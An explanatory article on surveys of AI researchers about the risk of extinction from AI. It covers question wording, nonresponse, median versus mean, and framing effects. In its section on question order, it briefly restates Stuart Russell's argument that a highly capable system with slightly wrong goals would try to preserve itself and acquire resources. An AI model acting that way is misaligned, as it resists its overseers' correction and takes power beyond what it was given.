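# Surveys of AI researchers on extinction risk: question wording, nonresponse and the use of the answers as bounds

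## What are these surveys, and what did they ask?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire about the future of artificial intelligence for people who publish research in the field. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and its co-founder Katja Grace led all four surveys. Most of the questions ask when machines will be able to do a particular task, a particular job, or all human work. A smaller set is about the consequences of AI, and a few of these ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. When a newspaper or policy paper states that AI researchers see a 5% or 10% chance of AI destroying humanity, the number usually comes from those few questions.

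There are no past cases from which to calculate such a probability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 wave, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) treat researchers' predictions as one noisy source among several, alongside trend extrapolation, economic models and forecasting markets. They say their respondents know AI research but have, as far as anyone knows, no unusual skill at forecasting. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long post on the survey's methods, Grace gives a more modest reason for asking. People have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about an existential catastrophe, which would be reassuring if it were true. A survey can check this directly because it concerns researchers' opinions, but it is harder to establish whether those opinions are any guide to the risk itself.

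Other writers mostly use the results as a benchmark. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 2023 wave's date for human-level AI and warns about selection and question framing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered ESPAI question to the audience of an event at Harvard University and compared their mean answer of 50.5% with the 16.2% that AI researchers had given in 2023. Journalists do the same. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covered a 2026 series of video interviews in which twelve current and former employees of large AI laboratories talked about extinction, and cited ESPAI for a broader sample.

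### The four waves

AI Impacts selects its experts by where they have published. For the first two waves, it wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023 it added ICLR, a conference of similar standing; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI topics; and the Journal of Machine Learning Research.

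| Wave | Fieldwork | Authors invited | Number invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | fewer than about 2,350 | 352 | above 15% |
| 2022 | about August 2022 | random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | about 4,300 | 738 | about 17% |
| 2023 | 11–24 October 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 2023 authors at six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 kept for analysis) | 10% |

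The response counts for the first three waves come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates and number of invitations for 2023 come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The numbers invited in 2016 and 2022 are inferred from response rates. AI Impacts puts the 2022 rate at roughly 17%, which implies about 4,300 invitations for 738 responses. It describes the 2016 rate as somewhat higher than the 2023 rate, which sets an upper limit on the number invited in 2016. The 2022 date is also approximate, based on Grace and her co-authors' statement that the wave took place fourteen months before the next.

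The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, a Hungarian news site that covered the results after AI Impacts published them in September 2026, some 21 months after the fieldwork. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts dropped 472 of the 2,052 respondents, almost a quarter, because it had invited them by mistake. If the list of 19,874 addresses also included people invited by mistake, the response rate among the authors it meant to invite could be somewhat above or below 10%. AI Impacts describes the 2024 wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with its own count of 2,778 respondents the year before.

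In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts counted anyone who answered at least one question as having responded, and it calculated the response rate as a share of working email addresses. It had emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed. Including the failed addresses would lower the rate to just under 14%.

In each wave from 2022 on, most of the invited authors did not take part. Nonresponse bias is the difference between the respondents' answers and the answers the whole invited group would have given. A low response rate allows for such a difference but does not prove that one exists. If the 85% who did not respond in 2023 held the same mix of views as those who did, the bias would be zero.

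The people invited were authors who had published at particular venues in a particular year, a narrower group than "AI experts". Portfolio repeats a caution from the 2024 report that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Expanding from two venues to six seems to have made little difference, at least in 2023, when Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in their sample held very similar opinions to the rest.

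### What the survey means by human-level AI

Several questions depend on the term high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. The survey defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", that is, to consider whether someone could build such machines, regardless of whether firms would use them. A system that outdid people at all office work but could not wire a house would not qualify, nor would one that could do everything but at twice the cost of a human worker.

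The second term, full automation of labor (FAOL), is defined by occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. The jury exception and the emphasis on feasibility also apply here.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) sound almost equivalent, but respondents gave very different dates for them. In 2023, 1,714 people answered a timing question about HLMI and 774 answered one about FAOL. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart. Only the HLMI question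 told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the FAOL question first led them through several specific occupations. Some respondents may also have taken automation to mean adoption, despite being told to consider only feasibility. The question on long-run outcomes, which matters for the extinction debate, uses the HLMI definition, so the people who answered it may have pictured quite different machines, or the same machines at very different dates.

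### The outcome question

The oldest question that mentions extinction begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then indicate how positive or negative they expect the overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run" by dividing 100% among five kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | Median 2016 | Median 2023 | Mean 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 10% | 23% |
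| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 9% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, gives the 2016 medians, and the 2023 figures come from AI Impacts. The question has stayed in the survey since 2016. AI Impacts reports that it has kept its questions almost unchanged and has mainly added new ones.

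Two features of the wording limit what the 5% in the last row can mean. The question is conditional on HLMI being built, so a respondent who doubts that it ever will be must set the doubt aside. Extinction is also given only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so a respondent might have counted a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a disaster that kills a large part of humanity and leaves the rest to recover.

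### The three extinction questions

In 2022 AI Impacts added questions that name the bad outcome directly. Each begins "What probability do you put on", then names a cause, and continues "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause differs between questions, and one version ends with a time limit.

| Wording | Cause named | Time limit | Waves | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 |
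|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | none | 2022, 2023, 2024 | 149 | 1,321 |
| Loss-of-control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 2022, 2023, 2024 | 162 | 661 |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 2023, 2024 | not asked | 655 |

None of the three questions is conditional on HLMI. A person who thinks that such machines would be very dangerous but will probably never exist could therefore give a high figure for the outcome question and a low one for these three. The general wording is the broadest of the three because it covers extinction or disempowerment through AI at any date and by any route, including deliberate misuse by people who remain in full control of their systems.

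Since all three questions date from 2022 or later, any comparison that reaches back to 2016 has to rest on the outcome question.

People who retell the question often leave out the second half of the shared phrase, about disempowerment. AI Impacts explains that it wanted to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even though some people are still alive. As a result, nobody can tell how much of an answer of, say, 10% stands for literal extinction. Grace suspects that the share may be low, because some respondents wrote in other catastrophes and because, in her experience, AI researchers more often voice concern about other things. She also points out that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. Grace and colleagues found that answers to the outcome question were close to answers to the extinction questions. They take this as a sign that most of the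 weight on "extremely bad" refers to extinction or disempowerment, and not to some milder disaster. These readings can both be true, since neither separates extinction from disempowerment.

### Why so few people answered each wording

To cover many topics in about a quarter of an hour, AI Impacts sends most questions to a random subset of respondents. In 2023, each person who got that far was shown one of the three extinction questions. About half received the general wording and about a quarter received each of the others, which is why the hundred-year wording has only 655 answers in a survey of 2,778 people. Together, the three wordings drew 2,637 answers, or 95% of everyone who answered any question. The outcome question, which went to everyone, drew 2,704, or 97%. For 2024, Portfolio gives 1,489 answers to the three wordings together, or 94% of the 1,580 people in the analysis.

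The 2022 survey had 738 respondents but only 149 and 162 answers to these questions. In that survey too, AI Impacts randomly assigned most questions to only part of the sample.

Random assignment also makes it possible to measure framing effects, which are differences in answers caused by how a question is asked when the thing asked about is the same or nearly the same. If respondents could choose their question, or if different conferences received different versions, a difference in answers might only reflect a difference between the people. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, so any gap larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. However, no respondent answers more than one of the three extinction questions, so the comparison cannot show whether an individual would have answered two of them inconsistently.

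The standard error of a mean measures how far it would typically stray through chance alone. It is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. For the general wording in 2023, this is 23 divided by the square root of 1,321, or about 0.6 percentage points. In 2022, with 149 answers and a standard deviation of 22.1, it was about 1.8 points. Using a small, randomly chosen subgroup makes the estimate for all respondents less precise without biasing it. Random assignment doesn't correct any bias caused by people who never opened the questionnaire.

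### How 5% and 16% can describe the same answers

For the general wording in 2023, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both are correct. Suppose that five researchers answer 0%, 0%, 5%, 25% and 50%. The median is the answer in the middle when they stand in order, here 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people:

(0 + 0 + 5 + 25 + 50) / 5 = 80 / 5 = 16%

If the most worried of the five goes from 50% to 100%, the mean rises from 16% to 26% and the median stays at 5%. If instead the person in the middle goes from 5% to 10%, the median doubles and the mean rises only from 16% to 17%. The real data resemble the second case. Portfolio reports that the median for the general wording rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

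On the outcome question, each respondent's five percentages must add up to 100, so the five means for 2023 do too. The five medians add up to 75 because each is calculated separately and may come from a different respondent, so together they are not a forecast that anybody made.

Headlines tend to present the median answer as a joint statement, as in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, even though the answers varied very widely. A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents said 5% or less and at least half said 5% or more, in answer to a question that counted disempowerment as well as extinction.

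The median is the better figure for showing what a typical respondent thinks, and the mean is better for combining the whole group's answers into a single probability with equal weight for each member. The mean depends mostly on the highest answers, though. In the invented example, two of the five researchers supply 75 of the 80 points.

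## How much do the answers about extinction depend on the wording?

In the 2023 wave, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on which question a person received, and the mean ranged from 9% to 19.4%. The figures below for the three extinction questions and the 2023 figures for the outcome question come from Grace and colleagues. The outcome question's 2022 figures match those in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

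| Question | Wave | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% |
| Loss-of-control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% |
| Loss-of-control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% |
| Hundred-year | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% |
| Outcome question, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 14% | – | 5% |
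| Outcome question, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 9% | – | 5% |

Among the three extinction questions, wording changes the median by a factor of two and the mean by up to 5 percentage points. If the outcome question is included, the means also differ by a factor of about two. These effects are moderate, and much smaller than the gap of almost seventy years between the two timing questions. They are also small compared with the disagreement among respondents. Switching from the general to the loss-of-control wording raises the mean by about an eighth of a standard deviation.

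However, some of the differences go in a direction that violates the rules of probability. The doubling of the median makes the effect of wording look larger than it is.

### How round numbers can double a median

People mostly answer a question like this with round numbers such as 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50%, a pattern known as heaping. The median therefore tends to jump from one popular number to the next.

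Suppose 59 of 100 respondents answer 5% or less, many of them exactly 5%, and the other 41 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%. If ten people change their answers from 5% to 10%, 51 respondents are at 10% or above and the median is 10%. The mean rises by only half a percentage point.

The real shares are very close to this example. Grace and colleagues found that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or higher, depending on the extinction question. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control wording, because only that wording had a median of 10%. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, explains the jump in the same way and suggests that the "real" median is more like 8%. That estimate assumes that people who wrote 5% or 10% were rounding from a smooth range of beliefs in between, which is plausible but cannot be checked from the answers.

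Heaping does not explain the whole difference, since the means differ by more than half a point. The interquartile range, the distance between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the ordered list, was 19 points for the general wording and 29 for the loss-of-control wording. Given the medians, the top of this range must have been between 19% and 24% for the general wording and between 29% and 39% for the loss-of-control wording. So the wording also affected high estimates, well above 5% and 10%.

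Heaping can also give two questions the same median of 5% even though people answered them quite differently. On the outcome question in 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% and 37.8% gave at least 10%, so a fifth gave 5% or slightly more. The median would have stayed at 5% unless about eight more respondents in a hundred had dropped below 5%, or about twelve more had risen to 10%. In 2022, about two more in a hundred rising to 10% would have doubled the median, because 48% had already given at least 10%.

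It matters whether a report uses "at least 10%" or "more than 10%", because only the first includes people who answered exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues use "at least 10%" in their abstract and "10% or higher" in their chart, but a sentence in the body of the paper uses "greater than 10%" for the same shares. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of AI experts, repeats the slip by restating the AI Impacts result as roughly 40% of respondents giving more than 10%. The true share above 10% must be lower than the published one, possibly by a lot. For the general wording, the quartiles guarantee only that a quarter of respondents answered 19% or more.

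### The narrower question got the higher answer

The general wording covers extinction through AI advances of any kind, including loss of control. A person with coherent probabilities therefore cannot give extinction through loss of control the higher probability. Yet the loss-of-control wording produced a higher mean and median in both 2022 and 2023.

AI Impacts pointed this out itself in 2022 and suggested two explanations. One was chance, because different random groups had answered the two questions. The other was the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture.

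The published figures are enough to test the first explanation. The standard error of a difference between two independent means is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For 2023 this gives:

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) = √(0.40 + 1.02) ≈ 1.2 points

In 2023 the difference was 3.2 points, about 2.7 standard errors. If the two wordings had the same mean, a gap this large in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time. In 2022 the difference was 4.8 points with a standard error of about 2.7, and chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Noise was therefore a reasonable explanation when AI Impacts offered it, but it is a poor one given the larger 2023 sample. Combining the waves, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a difference of about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1. This comparison understates the evidence against chance because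 it assumes equal means, while coherent respondents should have given the loss-of-control wording a lower mean.

The hundred-year wording also narrows the general one, by adding a deadline, and this time the mean fell by 1.8 points. The standard error is 1.1 points, so the drop could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the averages put nearly 90% of the total risk within the next century. This could mean that most respondents expect the dangerous period to come fairly soon, or that they hardly noticed the time limit.

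### Assuming HLMI lowers the answer

In 2023, the mean answer to the outcome question was 9%, lower than the 16.2% for the general wording. The outcome question should get the higher figure, because it assumes that HLMI will exist and because "extremely bad" can cover disasters other than extinction.

A little algebra shows how odd this is. Let *p* be the probability that HLMI ever exists, *a* the probability of catastrophe if it does, and *b* the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe if it does not. The overall probability is then

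*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If *a* is 9%, as in the outcome question, and *p* is 80%, *b* would have to be 45% for the total to reach 16.2%. If *p* is 90%, *b* would have to be 81%. AI that never learns to do everything humans can do would then have to be several times more dangerous than AI that does. Weaker systems could help someone make a terrible weapon, and extinction might come before anyone builds HLMI, but it is hard to believe that many researchers hold views this extreme.

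Chance cannot explain the gap of 7.2 points. A mean of 9% limits how widely the percentages can vary, and even with the widest possible spread the gap is at least six standard errors.

The gap can't come from differences between respondents either, because nearly the same people gave both sets of answers. The mean extinction answer across all three wordings is about 16.6%, so on average, respondents' extinction answers were roughly 7.5 points higher than their own outcome answers.

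This average doesn't show how many people gave a higher figure for extinction. If those who did raised their answer by 25 points on average, they must make up at least 30% of respondents; if they raised it by 50 points, at least 15%. High answers seem to account for most of the difference. Only one respondent in ten gave 25% or more on the outcome question, while a quarter of those with the general wording gave at least 19%. AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, so anyone can check person by person whether a minority changed their answers drastically or most people changed theirs a little.

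### Naming a cause

One possible explanation is support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994. On this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain support, *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is

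*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

If a broad description A covers two narrower possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then *s*(A) is at most *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂). Spelling out the possibilities reminds people of things they would otherwise overlook. For example, someone estimating the chance that a flight will be late may think only of bad weather, and would probably arrive at a higher total if asked about weather, strikes and engine trouble separately.

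The loss-of-control wording gives a way that AI might cause extinction, while the general wording leaves respondents to work one out for themselves. The direction of the difference in both waves therefore fits support theory. So do the lower answers to the outcome question, where extinction appears only in brackets as an example of one of five outcomes.

The inequality fits less closely than it seems to, though, because it compares the whole with the sum of its parts. It allows a single part to get more support than the whole but doesn't require it. When people judge a part more probable than the whole, psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, from work by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of a politically active woman and judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. thezvi suspects the same mistake here.

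thezvi also raises a possibility that would change how to use the numbers. Mentioning loss of control might bias people, or it might make them think about a danger that they had been ignoring. In the first case the loss-of-control answers are too high. In the second, the general answers are too low, and the loss-of-control answers are the better considered ones. The published averages are equally compatible with both. An experiment could help by asking one group separately about loss of control, deliberate misuse and all other causes, and comparing the sum with another group's answer to the general wording. It would at least show how much people leave out when nobody prompts them.

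### Five boxes instead of one

A second explanation applies only to the outcome question. When people divide probability among a list of options, their answers drift towards an even split, an effect that Craig Fox and Robert Clemen studied and called partition dependence. An even split among five options puts 20% on each. A question about a single event in effect offers only two options, that it happens or that it doesn't, so an even split puts 50% on each.

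A simple version of the idea treats each answer as a mixture of the even share and the respondent's own belief:

answer = λ × even share + (1 − λ) × belief

Here λ is the strength of the pull towards an even split. For a given belief, the answer to the single question exceeds the answer in the box by λ × (50 − 20), or 30λ points. The observed gap of 7.2 points therefore requires λ to be 0.24, and the formula then reproduces both means if the average belief is about 5.5%.

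The medians rule out this version. With λ at 0.24, even a person certain that AI would not cause extinction would answer 12% to the general wording (0.24 × 50), but the median answer was only 5%. The pull might instead come from a minority who have no idea and split evenly whatever the format. They would have to make up 24% of respondents and all answer 50% to the general wording. The quartiles nearly rule this out, because at most a quarter of respondents gave more than 24%, so hardly anyone outside this minority could have given a high answer. Partition dependence may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

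The 2022 results also make it hard to attribute the difference to the five boxes alone. Respondents had the same boxes then, so the gap should have been about as large in both years. Instead, the means were 14% on the outcome question and 15.7% on the general wording, a gap of only 1.7 points. Small samples make the 2022 gap uncertain by about 2 points, which is too little to make a true gap of 7.2 points likely. Support theory has the same problem explaining this gap, but not the loss-of-control result, which appeared in both years.

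There are still signs that the answer options affect the responses. In 2023 the mean probability for "more or less neutral" was 21%, close to the 20% that an even split across the five options would give. thezvi thinks this answer makes no sense for machines that outdo humans at everything, since they could hardly leave the world much as it was. Some respondents may have expected the good and bad effects to roughly cancel out, while others may have given the option some probability only because it was listed.

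The layout could also have lowered the last figure. In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), all five boxes start at 0, and "extremely bad" comes last. A respondent who had assigned all 100% to the first four would leave it at 0. The extinction questions start with an empty field instead. A quarter of respondents in 2022 put 0% on "extremely bad", although many of them may have meant it.

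### The order of the questions

In the 2022 questionnaire, the outcome question is in the third of seven parts, and the extinction questions come much later, after two blocks on AI safety. One block presents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system with slightly wrong goals could produce disastrous results, and would try to preserve itself and acquire resources. The other defines AI safety research and lists work on long-term existential risks as an example. Reading about these dangers first might well lead people to give a higher probability of extinction.

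The printed order is only a rough guide to what people saw in 2022, because the export omits the survey's flow and most respondents received only some of the blocks. AI Impacts confirms that the extinction questions came at the end of the 2023 survey.

Question order could therefore help explain why answers to the extinction questions were higher than those to the outcome question. It cannot explain why the loss-of-control wording produced higher answers than the general wording, because AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one or the other at the same point in the survey.

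Question order is also one of the few things that could explain the wider gap in 2023, because AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions between the two waves. In 2023, about half of the respondents rated their concern about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they reached the outcome question. The 2022 questionnaire did not ask for these ratings. Thinking about lesser harms may have led people to shift probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad". The results fit this explanation but are only suggestive. The median for "on balance bad" rose from 10% to 15%, and the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts chose at random who would rate the everyday harms, so comparing the two halves' outcome answers would measure the effect directly.

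### What counts as severe disempowerment

The last explanation is the most charitable to the respondents because it means many of them did not contradict themselves. In one possible future, AI systems own nearly everything and make all the important decisions, while people live comfortably but can never take back control. A researcher may count this as "severe disempowerment" in the extinction question, yet consider it bad but not "extremely bad" and put it under "on balance bad" in the outcome question, and a few people might even call it good.

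The mean for "on balance bad" was 18% in 2023, which is large enough for 7 of those points to represent futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses power. The outcome question may encourage this reading because its only example of an extremely bad future is extinction.

The same ambiguity might explain the loss-of-control result. If people cannot control advanced AI, they have already lost some power, which is close to one of the two outcomes in the question. Nothing in the general wording suggests that connection. Respondents may also have objected to saying that AI advances "cause" extinction, if they would rather blame the people who failed to manage the technology. They would then give a higher probability when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause.

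Neither reading fits the questions perfectly. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" should exclude mild cases, and a failure of control that destroyed humanity would still be a result of AI advances. The small gap in 2022 also counts against this explanation, because the wording about disempowerment was the same.

AI Impacts tests questions by having people think aloud as they answer, and such interviews could show how researchers understand "disempowerment". Asking about extinction and disempowerment separately would be simpler. Until someone does, similar answers to the outcome and extinction questions are weak evidence that respondents were picturing the same futures. The similarity that Grace and colleagues point to is much weaker for the means than for the medians, which change little because answers cluster on round numbers.

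### Are the answers consistent?

Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the extinction questions as "mostly consistent", with medians of 5% or 10%, but thezvi calls the same figures "a direct contradiction". They disagree mostly about what should count as consistent.

AI Impacts' main claim is that at least half of the people who received each of the four questions gave a probability of 5% or more. This holds up well, since even on the outcome question, which has the lowest mean, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%.

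AI Impacts gives one weaker argument that researchers as a whole must put at least 5% on catastrophe from any cause at any time. It reasons from the answers of two random groups, one of which gave at least 5% for the next hundred years and the other at least 5% for loss of control. The argument relies on the rule that a part cannot be more probable than the whole, but the loss-of-control result shows that the respondents, taken together, broke that rule. The conclusion does not need this argument, because the general question covers any cause at any time and its median answer is 5%.

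The contradiction makes it hard to choose a single number. It is impossible to tell from the published averages whether 9%, 16% or 19% is closest to what the respondents believe, or whether most of them had a settled belief before they saw the question. thezvi proposes reporting a median of 5–10% and a mean of 9–19%, depending on framing. This is less convenient than "5%" or "10%", but it describes the 2023 answers much more fairly.

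Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects more broadly. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way inherently promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. AI Impacts invited him to take its survey in 2023, and he declined after reading the questions.

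Comparing the four wordings cannot settle whether he is right, because they all mention extinction. The outcome question emphasizes it least, since it also offers four alternatives, including very good results. Its mean was less than half that of the loss-of-control wording, which gives his objection some support, but 38% of respondents still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. A better test would be to ask researchers to describe the worst result of AI that they take seriously, without suggesting one, and then ask how likely they think it is.

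## How large can the effect of question format become?

Rewording the extinction questions changed the median answer by at most a factor of two. Other changes of format have had much larger effects. In the 2023 wave, the date at which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at everything moved by 69 years when the question was about occupations instead of tasks. It moved by 17 years when respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates instead of dates for fixed probabilities. The largest effect was in a survey of college graduates, whose median probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when they saw examples of rare events and answered in odds.

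The graduates' result is the most relevant here because it is about extinction. If AI researchers reacted the same way, the familiar 5% figure would be due in large part to AI Impacts asking for a percentage.

### Tasks against occupations

An occupation is either one complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task (HLMI) should also be able to take over every occupation (FAOL), or be close to it. The 69-year gap between the two forecasts is therefore hard to explain. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not limited to one sample.

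The gap looks less extreme in probabilities than in years. The FAOL curve rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116. A straight line between those points puts it at 15% in 2047, when the HLMI curve is at 50%. The real curve is probably somewhat higher then, because curves like this tend to flatten as they rise. So in 2047 the two wordings give probabilities that differ by a factor of perhaps two or three, which is slightly larger than the gap between any two extinction questions.

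One possible cause is the questions that came just before the FAOL question. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers) and jobs in the natural and social sciences (77). Someone who has just thought of a job that will be very hard to automate has an obvious reason to pick a late date for all jobs. The HLMI question also covers the hardest cases, but it doesn't prompt respondents to think of one.

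Another result from the same survey suggests that people who answered the HLMI question did overlook hard cases. The average forecast was 27 years for AI that can solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, but only 24 years for HLMI, although a single task should not take longer than all tasks together. However, only about 250 people gave estimates for each task, so the three-year difference could be due to chance. One could also argue that HLMI need not do what no human worker has yet managed.

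The HLMI question's assumption of undisrupted science is a less convincing explanation. If it were right, the FAOL dates would be later because respondents expected a war or a collapse. Suppose everyone expects HLMI and FAOL at the same moment, and a disruption would stop progress for good. A straight line between the HLMI dates (10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047) gives about 30% by 2037, when FAOL is at 10%. Disruption would have to prevent two-thirds of the arrivals expected by then. It would prevent at least as large a share of later arrivals, because there is more time for something to go wrong, so FAOL could never get much above 33%. But the FAOL forecast reaches 50% in 2116. A disruption that only delayed progress would fit better, but it would have to delay science by many decades in a large share of the futures that respondents imagined.

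Readers can easily confuse the feasibility of automation with its adoption, because in ordinary speech a job is automated only when machines actually do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Language models did most of the drafting of that review, so it is limited evidence about human readers, but the people who checked it left the description in. Grace and colleagues also suspect, from their experience of testing questions, that people think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks.

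The lead-in and the confusion with adoption seem the most likely causes, but the 2023 data cannot separate their effects because everyone who got the FAOL question got the same lead-in. AI Impacts could test the lead-in's effect in a future survey by leaving out the occupations for a random half of the people who get that question.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

Every timing question in the survey comes in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will take until the event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that it will have happened within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the question uses 40 years instead of 50 because an earlier survey did so by mistake, and AI Impacts has kept it so that the surveys stay comparable. Each person gets one format, chosen at random, for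 the whole survey.

A respondent might think HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 60. In the fixed-probabilities format, she would answer 5, 20 and 60 years. In the fixed-years format, she would give probabilities for the years listed, perhaps 25%, 50% and 75%. Both sets of answers lie on the same curve, so a group of people like her should produce the same average date in either format.

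In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the fixed-years group gave the same chance within 34 years, a difference of 17 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* estimates that framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years when the definition stays the same, which is slightly too low for this case. The difference is also larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 waves.

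The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, because Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate. They average the curves rather than the dates, so the result is 24 years rather than 25.5, the midpoint of 17 and 34.

The fixed-years format also produced later dates in earlier waves, plausibly because it lets respondents express more doubt. A person who thinks HLMI may never arrive can give a low probability for all three dates. In the other format, the same person has to name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely, even though there may be no such year. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years, but others may have given a number only because the question asked for one.

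Some respondents also misunderstood the task, although they all publish in a highly mathematical field. About 7% of respondents (196 people) rated an event less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues removed these answers. Seven of the 196 had made their probabilities for the different dates add up to 100%, as if each date were a separate outcome.

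The hundred-year extinction question uses the fixed-years format: it names a period and asks for a probability. If the format effect also applied to extinction, researchers would seem more pessimistic if asked for the year by which extinction reaches a probability of 5%. This is speculative, because most respondents presumably think that extinction through AI will never become likely, so many could not name a year. But it is a reason not to assume that format effects always inflate estimates of the risk.

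### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The odds result comes from a side project of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 912 college graduates.

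The graduates first answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, they saw ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of each risk happening by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

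| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Measured by the medians, AI's share of the total risk hardly changed, going from two-fifths in the first survey to half in the second. The graduates seem to have had some idea of how the two risks compare, but no stable idea of how large they are.

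Grace and colleagues describe this as a difference between ways of asking. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director explained that his team surveyed the same people twice, though the study is often retold as an experiment with two groups. The second survey therefore changed three things at once: it used odds, it gave examples of very unlikely events, and it asked a question that the graduates had already answered. Someone who sees a question again alongside such examples may well conclude that their first answer was too high.

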